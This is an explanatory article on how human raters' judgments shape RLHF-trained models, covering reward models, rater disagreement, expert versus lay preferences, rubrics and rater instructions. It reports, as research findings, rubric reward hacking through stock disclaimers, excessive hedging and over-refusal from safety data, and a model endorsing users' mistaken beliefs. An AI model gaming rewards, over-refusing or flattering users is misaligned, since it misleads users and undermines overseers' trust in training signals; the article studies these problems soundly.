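# Why two high-quality groups of raters can train AI models that behave differently

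## How raters' judgments become a model's behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI assistants on people's judgments of which answers are better. A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing, which gives it broad knowledge but no settled way of answering questions. Developers then ask raters (also called annotators or labelers) to compare the model's answers, and adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones the raters preferred.

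A model trained on raters' judgments learns the habits behind their choices as well as their knowledge. Two careful, competent groups can therefore train assistants that behave differently. One assistant may hedge more than the other, cite different sources, or take longer to reach a recommendation.

OpenAI used the method in 2022 to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the process in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers for the model to imitate and then ranked answers that the model wrote. They say that this procedure fits the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions.

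### One prompt, from two answers to a changed model

One of OpenAI's test prompts asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. Suppose the model writes two answers. Answer A says the pumpkin will burst. Answer B says the outcome depends on the ball's weight and speed and the pumpkin's density, and lists several possibilities. A rater reads both and picks one with the instructions in mind. The resulting record, called a comparison, holds the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but not the reason for the choice.

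Ouyang and colleagues sped up this stage by showing raters between four and nine answers at a time, so that one ranking yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. To save money, they had only one contractor judge most of these comparisons. When several raters judge the same pair, the developer has to combine their judgments, often by majority vote.

The comparisons then train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Developers usually assume that these scores relate to people's choices through the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, the chance that a rater prefers A is

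$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If A scores 1.1 higher than B, the reward model predicts that A wins 75% of the time, because 1/(1 + e^−1.1) ≈ 0.75. It predicts an even split when the scores are equal, and 90% when A scores 2.2 higher. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding five points to the score of every answer to the same prompt doesn't change it.

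Training runs this calculation in reverse, from the raters' choices to the scores. The reward model starts with poor scores, and each comparison adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.29 if that probability was 75% and 1.39 if it was 25%, so confident mistakes change the scores most. If three in four raters pick the blunt answer about the pumpkin, the best-fitting difference in scores is about 1.1 in its favour, and if another group picks the qualified answer just as often, the difference is about −1.1.

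In the last stage, the developer trains the policy, the model that will eventually talk to users. The policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels in this stage. Any feature that the reward model has learned to score highly, such as a qualification in the first sentence, can therefore spread to answers to questions that no rater saw.

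InstructGPT's actual answer about the pumpkin began with a claim that the outcome was impossible to predict accurately, then listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues thought the pumpkin would probably just explode, and they counted the answer as excessive hedging. They suspected the habit arose partly because their instructions told raters to reward epistemic humility (candour about what one does not know), so raters favoured hedged answers and the reward model learned that pattern. They did not train a comparison model on other instructions, so this explanation is a guess at each step from the instructions to the model's behaviour.

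Developers can skip the separate reward model by using direct preference optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that raters' comparisons can adjust the policy directly, under the same Bradley-Terry assumption.

### What makes a rater high-quality

A high-quality rater here means someone who reads the instructions and both answers before choosing, has the knowledge the task requires, and makes the same choice when shown the same pair again.

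Developers use several methods to find high-quality raters. Ouyang and colleagues screened applicants partly on how well they recognised sensitive prompts and how often they agreed with the researchers' own labels. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, says that finished work is commonly checked for agreement with "gold" labels supplied by the designers and for agreement among the raters. Both checks catch carelessness, but they can also exclude careful raters who disagree with the designers or the majority.

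*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brings two terms from the social sciences, reliability and validity, to the study of computer systems. Reliability is whether repeating a measurement gives the same result, and validity, which the paper treats as a matter of degree, is whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. One of the paper's examples is American healthcare software that selects patients for extra support by forecasting the cost of their care. Such forecasts can be highly repeatable, but cost was a poor measure of need because Black and white patients with similar needs had different access to care and so had incurred very different costs. Only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black.

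Raters usually judge something like whether a response is "helpful". Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one rater may take this to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third easy to act on. A rater who always takes it to mean informative will make the same choices month after month and pass any test of consistency, so these tests can't show whether the developer wanted something else.

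Individual raters are not always consistent. In one dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, a rater scored the same exchange of greetings ("Hello", answered with an offer of help) at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. That is an extreme, hand-picked example, but a second dataset gives a better idea of how often raters are inconsistent. Raters scored how harmful various prompts were, and in 281 cases the same person scored two prompts that had the same meaning but different wording. The two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. Choosing between two concrete answers is probably easier than placing a prompt on a 100-point scale, so these figures may overstate how inconsistent raters are in ordinary comparisons.

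In the same dataset, the more consistent raters judged prompts more harmful, by 13 points on average, and dropping the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this link could be an effect of the scale, since a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary. Even so, a developer who keeps only consistent raters may unintentionally end up with a stricter group.

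### Why good raters disagree

Two groups of raters can each give the same judgments every time they are retested and still choose differently from each other, because a repeated judgment shows only that a rater applied the same standard twice. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* demonstrates this on a small scale, though its raters judged how similar two answers were, not which was better.

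In this 2026 paper, raters saw some pairs a second time, after a long delay and in reversed order, and largely repeated their first ratings. But they agreed only moderately with one another, and much less about meaning than about form.

Disagreement like this can have three quite different causes. Suppose raters compare two answers about whether a supplement lowers blood pressure. One says yes and cites a trial. The other calls the evidence weak and suggests asking a doctor. Most lay raters prefer the first, and most physicians prefer the second.

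Perhaps the lay raters made errors. They may have skimmed or overlooked a sentence, and would take back their choice if someone pointed this out. Or perhaps the physicians knew that the trial had twelve participants, while the lay raters saw only a citation. Some lay raters would then switch if they were told how small the trial was. It may also be that everyone knew about the small trial and noticed the advice to see a doctor, but the groups weighed a quick answer against a cautious one differently, in which case no further fact about the supplement would bring them to agree.

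A developer who misidentifies why raters disagree will choose the wrong remedy. Collecting more comparisons averages out random mistakes but doesn't correct a misunderstanding that a whole group shares, which is why *Beyond Consensus* (2026) separates systematic from random variation in its taxonomy of disagreement. Better information or more time to check sources helps when raters perceive different things, but if they weigh the same things differently, someone has to decide whose weighting the model should follow.

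Raters may disagree because someone made a mistake or because they honestly differ, and it is hard to tell which. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 items for whether one sentence follows from another, explained their labels, and then reviewed their own and each other's explanations. The review exposed many errors, but the items still had an average of 1.5 different labels after the annotators checked their own work, and 1.28 after their peers checked it. The items came from a collection with known disagreement, so the averages would be lower for ordinary material, but they show that some disagreement remains after a serious attempt to remove mistakes.

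*Diverging Preferences* (2024) provides the closest evidence for comparisons of chatbot answers. It sorts disagreements from two datasets by cause, and length, layout, personal taste and the handling of refusals are all recurring causes. Much of this disagreement seems to come from raters weighing these qualities differently, since people rarely misjudge which of two answers is longer.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to score 360 AI-written replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then scored the replies using the same rubric, which described every score. On the item for boundaries and disclaimers, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5, including 163 of the 170 replies that another psychiatrist gave a 4.

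In interviews, the strict psychiatrist said that a reply had to remind users they were talking to an AI and not a professional to earn a high score. The colleague was satisfied if the reply did not pose as therapy and pointed towards professional help. Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so the evidence that they were consistent is the regularity of the pattern, which held in 163 of 170 cases. Carelessness is a poor explanation for that regularity, although three psychiatrists are too few to represent their profession.

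Jafari and colleagues interpret the disagreement as a conflict of values that averaging cannot resolve. The distinction that Ghafouri and colleagues draw suggests that the two psychiatrists may instead have been answering different questions under one heading, in which case the developer should first clarify the question. Adding a line to the rubric to say whether a high score requires an explicit reminder would probably have brought the scores together, but the person who wrote that line would have decided for everyone whether an assistant ought to give such reminders.

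### Rubrics and AI judges

That person has become more important because developers no longer rely on human comparisons alone. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that AI judges (language models that score or compare answers on request) "increasingly replace human evaluators". Another substitute is the rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a grading model checks each answer against to produce the reward. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preference judgments as the two dominant forms of training feedback in fields where answers cannot be checked automatically.

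Human choices enter these systems at an earlier stage. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), stronger language models wrote the criteria from reference answers that stood in for expert supervision, so a flaw or bias in a reference answer could pass into the rubric. Other developers derive the criteria from human comparisons, and *Open Rubric System* (2026) warns that such rubrics can inherit quirks of those comparisons. According to *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), many methods for generating rubrics use a single general-purpose evaluator prompt, which leaves little room for a second group's point of view.

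A rubric can directly affect how often a model adds caveats. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics under study was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or formatting. Only 8.6% was for avoiding faults, such as false statements. After training, models scored much higher on the criteria for including things, but their scores on the other criteria stayed flat or fell. Under such a rubric, a model can earn points by adding a stock disclaimer to every answer, even where no rater would have wanted one.

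## Choosing the raters: what experts and lay people reward

A developer first has to choose the people who will compare answers directly or write the criteria for a rubric. One common choice is between expert raters, who have professional training in the answer's subject, and lay raters, who don't.

Suppose someone with a cold asks how much paracetamol is safe. The answer opens confidently, gives the usual adult limit of four grams in 24 hours and lists the doses neatly. A lay rater finds it clear and useful. A pharmacist notices that it leaves out the fact that many cold remedies already contain paracetamol, so someone who also takes paracetamol tablets can exceed the limit without knowing it.

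The pharmacist would have caught a wrong dose too, but an omission is harder to notice because nothing points to it. Technical words such as "hepatotoxicity" don't slow a pharmacist down, so an expert may reward a dense answer that other people struggle to follow. Someone who has treated overdoses may also worry more about a rare but serious outcome. A lay rater who can't check the dose has to rely on what anyone can see, such as length, layout, tone and the presence of citations.

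Professional training passes on tastes and habits along with knowledge. Experts may prefer an answer because they have spotted something other raters would care about if they knew of it, or because they like the style their profession teaches.

### Length and layout

Researchers can use MultiPref, a public collection of comparisons between chatbot answers, to test directly how much experts rely on visible features. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it contains 10,461 pairs of answers to 5,323 prompts. Two experts, defined as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field, and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each pair.

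Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, measured which traits these raters tended to choose. They divided the expert judgments into two sets, each with one judgment for each of about 10,000 pairs, and did the same with the non-expert judgments. They also used a fifth set of judgments by GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI language model from 2024. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then went through the pairs and recorded which answer was more verbose, which had more structured formatting, and so on down a list of traits. The researchers compared these records with the raters' choices, using a measure that they call strength:

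$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Relevance is the share of pairs with a clear pick instead of a tie. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond chance by comparing p_o, how often the raters chose the answer with more of the trait, with p_e, how often they would have done so by chance. Findeis and colleagues set p_e at 0.5 because the order of the answers was random, so kappa simplifies to 2p_o − 1.

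If one answer is clearly longer in 90% of pairs, and raters choose the longer answer in 67% of those, kappa is 0.34 and strength is 0.34 × 0.9, or about 0.31. Strength ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means raters tended to choose the answer with less of the trait.

| Trait of the chosen answer | Two expert sets | Two non-expert sets | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
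| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.16, 0.15 | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.21 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |
| More concise | −0.26, −0.27 | −0.31, −0.32 | −0.32 |

Experts and non-experts both preferred longer answers with more formatting, though experts' preference was slightly weaker. If every pair had one longer answer, the verbosity figures would mean that experts chose it about 65% of the time and non-experts about 68%. These five traits also varied most across the five sets. The sets differed by at most about 0.06 on every other trait listed, including acknowledging uncertainty.

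A developer who replaced MultiPref's crowdworkers with its experts would still collect choices that favour longer answers. This counts against the simple view that experts want short, plain answers and lay people want long, decorated ones.

Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may follow simpler rules of thumb than experts, and that GPT-4-Turbo's may be simpler still. But the experts' figures would look much the same if experts had made more random choices, since random choices move every strength towards zero. The two expert sets match to within 0.02, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because random choices average out over 10,000 pairs and would lower the figures in both sets equally.

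Looking at the pairs in which one expert chose the shorter answer could help tell these explanations apart. If the longer answer contained an error that experts could see, the second expert should usually have chosen the shorter one too. If the first expert was choosing at random, the second should still have tended to choose the longer one.

Strength is also an imperfect guide to what people care about. As Findeis and colleagues point out, it records a correlation. Longer answers often contain more information, so a rater who cares only about completeness will seem to prefer longer answers. Because strength is multiplied by relevance, it also favours traits that differ between the two answers in most pairs. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between the answers of two models, verbosity had a strength of 0.16 and factual correctness 0.11. Visitors may still care more about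 facts than length, because one answer is nearly always longer but both may be equally accurate.

### Trained writers and general readers

Experts and lay people differed far more when they judged literary writing. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 writers, nearly all from American master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and the same 20 sample excerpts from each author. The writers then served as expert judges, but never judged their own work. The lay judges were 131 college-educated people. Nobody told the judges that AI had written some of the passages. Three experts and five lay judges saw each pair of passages, and the majority decided.

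The experts chose the human passage as better written in 82.7% of the 150 pairs, and the lay judges did so in 44.0%, a gap of 38.7 points. Chakrabarty and Dhillon then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete books of 30 living authors, one author at a time. After this, both groups preferred the AI passages, the experts in 62.2% of 90 pairs and the lay judges in 68.9%, and the gap fell to 6.7 points.

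The judges also explained their choices in writing. Lay judges often praised a passage for flowing well or being easier to follow. Experts wrote more, averaging 126 words to the lay judges' 79, and discussed the narrator's voice, the imagery and the sentence structure. One lay judge complained that a passage in the style of David Foster Wallace had unbearably long sentences, though a reader who knows Wallace's work would expect long sentences. Experts could favor easy prose too. In an interview after the experiment, one of the writers admitted "looking primarily for just readability".

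*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), a companion paper, gives a better estimate of the gap because it has many more lay readers (516 in all, with 19 or 21 judging each pair) and analyses individual judgments instead of majority votes. The two papers have the same 28 writers, numbers of pairs and expert agreement figures, so they seem to draw on the same expert judgments and shouldn't count as independent findings.

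That difference in counting matters because a majority vote exaggerates a preference the judges share. If every judge independently prefers the human passage 70% of the time, a panel of three will prefer it in 78% of pairs and a panel of five in 84%. Converted to probabilities, the odds in the companion paper mean that a single expert chose the human passage over ordinary prompted AI text about 73% of the time, and a general reader about 43%. The gap between individual raters was therefore about 31 points, not 38.7.

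After fine-tuning, the probability of choosing the AI passage was 58% for an expert and 70% for a general reader. This 12-point gap was less than half the gap before fine-tuning. Chakrabarty and Dhillon had found no significant difference between the groups at this stage, but the larger set of judgments was enough to detect one.

The experts seem to have reacted to signs of machine writing that general readers didn't mind. Under ordinary prompting, experts were less likely to choose passages that scored higher on Pangram, a tool for detecting AI-written text, while general readers showed no such aversion. The frequency of clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link between Pangram's scores and the experts' choices. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, so fine-tuning had removed much of what the experts objected to.

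How much experts and lay people disagree therefore depends on the answers as well as the raters. For example, the two groups can't disagree about clichés if neither answer has any. A developer who finds little disagreement over one model's answers can't assume the same for the next model, whose answers may have different faults.

It is less clear whether the experts recognised better writing or the style they were trained in. Writers from a few programmes wrote all the human passages and also judged them. The experts agreed with each other on writing quality, with kappas of 0.41 to 0.67, but people who had learned the same taste would agree just as well.

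Lay judges in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment agreed with one another much less than experts did, with kappas between 0.07 and 0.22 across the quality and style judgments. On average they had a modest preference for AI text, but their tastes varied widely. They seem to have applied many different standards rather than sharing one that differed from the experts'.

### Emotional support

A preference for easy prose may do little harm in fiction, but when people ask for help with their troubles, an answer that feels supportive may also strengthen a mistaken belief. If someone writes that a colleague ignored her on purpose, "that sounds painful" comforts her, while "he was clearly trying to humiliate you" reinforces a belief that may be false.

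In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) call this kind of agreement "endorsement". It includes agreeing with the user's explanation of events or moral judgment of other people, and stirring up the user's emotions further. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts in three ways: without special instructions, as a close friend and as a therapist. Two other language models scored the answers. Both roles made the answers more soothing, but GPT-5.6 agreed with the user's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often as a friend than as a therapist.

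Ninety-four American adults without clinical training rated the 90 answers to 30 of the posts. Two trained raters from a university counselling programme independently assessed 60 of those answers. The lay raters' rubric asked about endorsement, but their majority vote identified only 18 of the 30 instances that both trained raters had marked. The lay raters seldom saw endorsement where the trained raters agreed there was none. They were better at recognising soothing, identifying 86% of the instances.

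Lay raters also found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful, with average scores of 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. A developer relying on those scores would have had little reason to choose the therapist's way of answering, or even to notice that the two differed.

Limited evidence suggests that lay people miss endorsement. It covers only 30 instances, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Even the trained raters agreed only moderately on endorsement (weighted kappa of 0.40, compared with 0.80 on soothing). The friend and the therapist also differed by only 13 points, so many pairs of answers may have been similar on endorsement, which would make equal helpfulness scores less surprising.

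The trained raters recorded what each answer did and how strongly, not which answers they preferred. A rater who notices endorsement in an answer may still think it right, for instance when a person really has been treated unfairly. The experiment shows that trained and lay raters notice different things, but it doesn't show whether they also reward different answers.

When therapists did rate the quality of answers, they agreed with the public. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) used 90 questions from an online counselling forum, each with one answer by a licensed therapist and one by ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. The researchers did not mention AI until the raters had finished scoring. Both the 150 members of the public and the 23 licensed therapists generally scored the AI answers higher for clarity, supportiveness, respect and overall appeal. The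 therapists also rated them as more professionally acceptable.

These therapists preferred AI answers to those written by other therapists, while the creative writers strongly preferred human passages to prompted AI text. One reason may be that the human work differed in quality. The writers earned $75 a passage and could take as long as they liked, whereas the therapists who wrote the answers were replying to strangers on a public message board. Another may be that Wang and colleagues asked about clarity and warmth, which people can judge without clinical training. The therapist sample was also small, and many of its results would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

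The therapists liked the chatbots' answers, but 70% said they were extremely unlikely to recommend chatbots to patients for the kind of advice given in a therapy session. Asking them only to compare answers would not record this reluctance.

### Three psychiatrists with one rubric

Experts can also disagree strongly among themselves. The three psychiatrists who scored 360 AI replies for Jafari and colleagues clashed over disclaimers, as described earlier, but they also agreed poorly on the other seven items of their rubric. To measure this, Jafari and colleagues used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which divides the variation in scores into parts:

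$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

The numerator is the variation from real differences between the answers. The denominator adds the variation from some raters being stricter overall, and everything left over, such as disagreements about particular answers and careless mistakes. The ICC is 1 if the raters agree exactly on every answer's score, and close to 0 if scores depend almost entirely on the rater or on chance.

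By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists' ICCs ranged from 0.087 for boundaries and disclaimers to 0.295 for active listening. The ICC for all items together was 0.269, so about 27% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the replies. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICCs to between 0.223 and 0.556, because some of the differences between the psychiatrists cancelled out.

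These low figures don't directly measure disagreement about which of two answers is better. The most lenient psychiatrist gave an average score of 4.19 out of 5, and the strictest gave 3.64. That difference lowers the ICC, but a rater who takes half a point off every answer will still prefer the same answer in a comparison.

The ICC also falls when the answers are of similar quality, because the numerator in its formula shrinks. In most categories of risk, the psychiatrists' scores were typically only about half a point from their average, a smaller disagreement than an ICC of 0.269 might suggest. They disagreed much more in places, such as on boundaries in GPT-5's replies, where the typical distance was 0.92 points.

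Jafari and colleagues' raters disagreed most about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations, with a typical distance of 0.602 points. Replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts were just behind at 0.598, followed by those that risked supporting self-harm at 0.566, although Jafari and colleagues say that suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement. Replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) produced the least, at 0.461. The difference between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be chance, but it is 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

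After the scoring, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes and identified three outlooks. The most lenient psychiatrist put safety first and judged every reply by asking, "could this hurt someone?" Replies that avoided harm generally passed, even if they offered little else. Another cared most about whether the person would seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply could fail by driving someone away. The strictest stressed culture and social circumstances, which a chatbot usually has no information about, and wanted it to state its limits.

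These outlooks could lead to different scores for a reply that gives a suicidal person only a crisis number. The safety-minded psychiatrist might accept it. The second might worry that the person would close the chat without calling, and the third might ask whether the person could use the service at all.

### Is the disagreement measurement error?

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed because of principled differences, not measurement error. The scores do differ in a consistent direction, which random errors would not produce. The most lenient psychiatrist scored higher than the strictest in 52% of cases and lower in only 15%.

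However, a consistent direction rules out only random error. Habitual leniency is a familiar error in rating scales and needn't come from a philosophy of care. Also, only one psychiatrist represented each outlook. The strictest may have given low scores because of a concern for culture, a literal reading of the rubric or a general reluctance to give high marks, and three people are too few to tell which.

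The interviews help, especially on boundaries, where the strictest psychiatrist described a specific rule that fits the scores. But they took place after the scoring, and the researchers used them to explain patterns they had already found. People asked to explain hundreds of past decisions may describe tidier reasoning than they used at the time.

Some of the statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. On boundaries, Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, was −0.203, so the psychiatrists agreed less than chance would predict. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that when one scored high, the others scored low. But the strictest gave nearly every reply a 2, while the most lenient gave 3s, 4s and 5s. A steady difference of that size is enough to make alpha negative, even if the two never ranked replies in opposite orders.

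The same run of 2s weakens a second argument, that two of the psychiatrists had different ideas of how empathy and boundaries relate. Jafari and colleagues infer this from the correlation between each psychiatrist's scores for the two qualities, which was 0.901 for one and only 0.051 for the strictest. A score that hardly ever changes can't correlate strongly with anything, so the low figure is weak evidence of what the strictest psychiatrist thought of empathy.

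The strictest psychiatrist also gave the highest scores on the two harm items, averaging 4.73 and 4.78. Jafari and colleagues treat this as a sign of a coherent view that the replies were both inadequate and dangerous. But they contradict themselves about the scale, saying first that 5 is the best score on every item and later that a high harm score means more harm. If 5 was the best score, the strictest psychiatrist considered the replies less harmful than the other two raters did, and this part of the argument fails.

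There is therefore a good case that the psychiatrists differed on principle about boundaries, but this is unproven for the rest of the rubric. Asking them to score some of the replies again a month later would show how much of the disagreement came from each rater's own inconsistency. Recruiting several psychiatrists with each outlook, and having them declare it before scoring, would show whether outlook predicts scores. Jafari and colleagues recommend such declarations for future work. They present their results as proof that this kind of disagreement can occur, though other panels still need to confirm the results.

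No lay raters took part alongside the psychiatrists, so the results don't show that experts agree less than lay people. In Chi and colleagues' experiment, individual lay raters had ICCs of 0.08 to 0.29, almost the same range as the psychiatrists, while the two trained raters reached 0.40 to 0.80 on a similar measure. The difference in tasks may partly explain why the trained raters agreed more than the psychiatrists. Chi and colleagues' raters recorded whether an answer did certain things and how strongly, whereas the psychiatrists judged how good it was. Experts may find it easier to agree on what an answer does than on how good it is.

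Specialist panels are often small, which is the immediate difficulty for a developer. On boundaries, the most lenient psychiatrist gave the 360 replies an average of 3.82 and the strictest an average of 2.13. A developer who could afford only one of these two would have concluded either that the models handled boundaries fairly well or that they nearly always fell short, depending on which one they hired.

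## Writing the instructions: how the same people come to judge differently

Developers can also change which answers the same raters prefer by rewriting their instructions. Two equally skilled teams will choose differently if one team's instructions put accuracy first and the other's put helpfulness first.

### Which aim comes first

OpenAI gave its raters opposite priorities at two stages of building InstructGPT in 2022. When contractors produced training data, Ouyang and colleagues told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the researchers told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The same team of contractors did both jobs, though a second group that had produced no training data also took part in the evaluations.

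Ouyang and colleagues did not put truthfulness and harmlessness first in training, because that would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request. The right policy varies by application, and they worried that a model trained to refuse some requests might also refuse innocent ones.

The evaluation instructions reversed the order of priorities, with one exception. Contractors were to prefer the more truthful and harmless answer in most cases, but to choose the other answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law.

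Suppose a user asks for a week of cheap dinners. One answer gives seven recipes and a shopping list but gets the price of lentils slightly wrong. The other covers only two dinners, with correct prices. A contractor following either the training or the evaluation instructions would choose the first answer, because it is much more helpful and the mistake is small. The two sets of instructions lead to different choices if the user asks how to come off a medicine and the fuller answer again contains a small mistake. A contractor following the training instructions would still choose the fuller answer, while one following the evaluation instructions would choose the accurate one.

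The two sets of instructions can therefore lead to different choices only when one answer is better on one aim and the other is better on another, and even then raters may choose the same answer. The case shows how far instructions can differ within one project. Ouyang and colleagues did not report having contractors judge the same pairs under both sets, so we cannot tell how many choices the difference changed.

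Raters for the chipmaker Nvidia worked from yet another order of priorities. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) published 7,118 comparisons and the raters' guidelines in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Raters had to consider first whether an answer followed the request, then whether it was correct, then its formatting and finally its clarity. If a user asks for a table, an answer that includes the table but has a factual slip should beat an accurate answer with no table. Under OpenAI's evaluation instructions, the accurate answer would usually win.

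Nvidia's guidelines also instructed raters to choose the shorter of two otherwise equal answers. Following this rule would counter the preference for longer answers that both experts and crowdworkers showed in MultiPref. However, in the guidelines' first worked example, the better answer is the longer of two correct ones about photosynthesis, partly because it adds more facts. A rater who learns more from examples than from rules could learn to prefer longer answers.

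Wang and colleagues think their guidance kept raters focused on substance. Raters had to explain each choice, and a language model sorted the explanations by topic. By its count, 61.4% discussed correctness and only 5.9% mentioned stylistic qualities such as friendliness or persuasiveness. But every rater had the same guidelines, so there is no comparison group. Raters who know they are supposed to judge correctness may also give it as their reason even when the layout swayed them.

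### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

Instructions also determine whose standard the raters apply. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call instructions prescriptive if raters must apply one belief set out in the guidelines, such as a company's definition of hate speech. They call instructions descriptive if raters give their own views, so that the results work like a survey. They urge developers to choose one deliberately and document the choice.

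If a developer asks two raters to apply the same definition of hate speech and they disagree, either one of them has misapplied it or the definition is unclear, and the developer should correct the rater or rewrite the definition. If the developer asks for their opinions instead, both verdicts are valid data.

A small change in wording can change which task a rater performs. Coyne gives several examples. A rater asked "Which best fits company policy?" will try to apply the designers' standard. A rater asked "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" has to estimate public opinion, while one asked "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" has to decide for themselves.

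Someone who reads a crude joke about politicians might reasonably think that it breaks company policy, that most people wouldn't mind it, and that the system should be allowed to tell it. If a developer recorded these answers only as votes for or against the joke, they would seem to contradict each other. Coyne relies on survey research that found tiny differences in wording can substantially change people's answers, and does not test the examples on raters.

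A prescriptive rule can still leave a lot to opinion. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) lists rules for Sparrow, a chatbot that DeepMind trained partly on raters' judgments of whether it had broken them. One rule forbids the chatbot to pretend to have a human identity or life history, and most raters will probably agree on whether an answer does that. Another forbids language that people could "reasonably" consider hateful or harassing, and two careful raters may disagree about what is reasonable.

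Developers often can't tell which rule a rater applied. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters usually keep no record of the guideline they used for each item, and proposes storing the guideline with the label. With this record, a developer could see when two raters had rejected the same answer for different reasons, or when no rule covered a disputed pair.

### When the instructions are silent

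Where the instructions leave a gap, raters have to fill it with their own assumptions. OpenAI encountered this with requests about self-harm. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that some raters favoured answers that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other regions. These raters may have been careful, but a rater who doesn't know where the user lives has to assume a location.

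Mu and colleagues give this as an example of underspecified instructions. It is an anecdote, so it doesn't show how often such gaps affect raters' choices. Two years earlier, InstructGPT's evaluation instructions had addressed a similar problem. They told contractors not to assume that "football" meant American football or that "the president" meant the American one. A line about phone numbers would have been just as easy to write, but only for someone who had foreseen the problem. Mu and colleagues note that correcting such a problem later often means relabelling the data or collecting more.

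Instructions for safety raters have to be detailed. For a request that the model should refuse outright, a simplified rule gives 7 points to a short apology with a statement that the model can't help. Raters deduct a point for each fault, such as judgmental language, and give 1 point to any refusal that contains forbidden material. For requests about methods of self-harm, OpenAI wanted the model to decline but also to acknowledge the user's emotional state. A rater who applied the first rule to these requests might deduct points for that acknowledgment.

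Mu and colleagues then had a language model do much of the judging by answering yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reply contained a short apology. The largest grading model matched the researchers' own labels 93.6% of the time on average, and the smallest 43.8%. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, a chatbot trained with these checks scored 97.1, one trained only to be helpful scored 95.8, and one trained on human safety judgments scored 91.7. The last score fits the concern that human safety data can make a model too cautious. Precise wording may not explain the whole improvement over human safety judgments, because the two methods also differed in who did the judging and how the judgments were used in training.

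### Whom and what raters have in mind

The raters who favoured the American hotline were probably picturing an American user. Instructions can tell raters whom to picture, or at least where the user will see the answer. Early in the InstructGPT project, contractors had to say whether an answer was "potentially harmful". Ouyang and colleagues dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the answer, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the answer would be inappropriate coming from a customer assistant. Raters applying that test could reject a violent scene that would suit a novelist.

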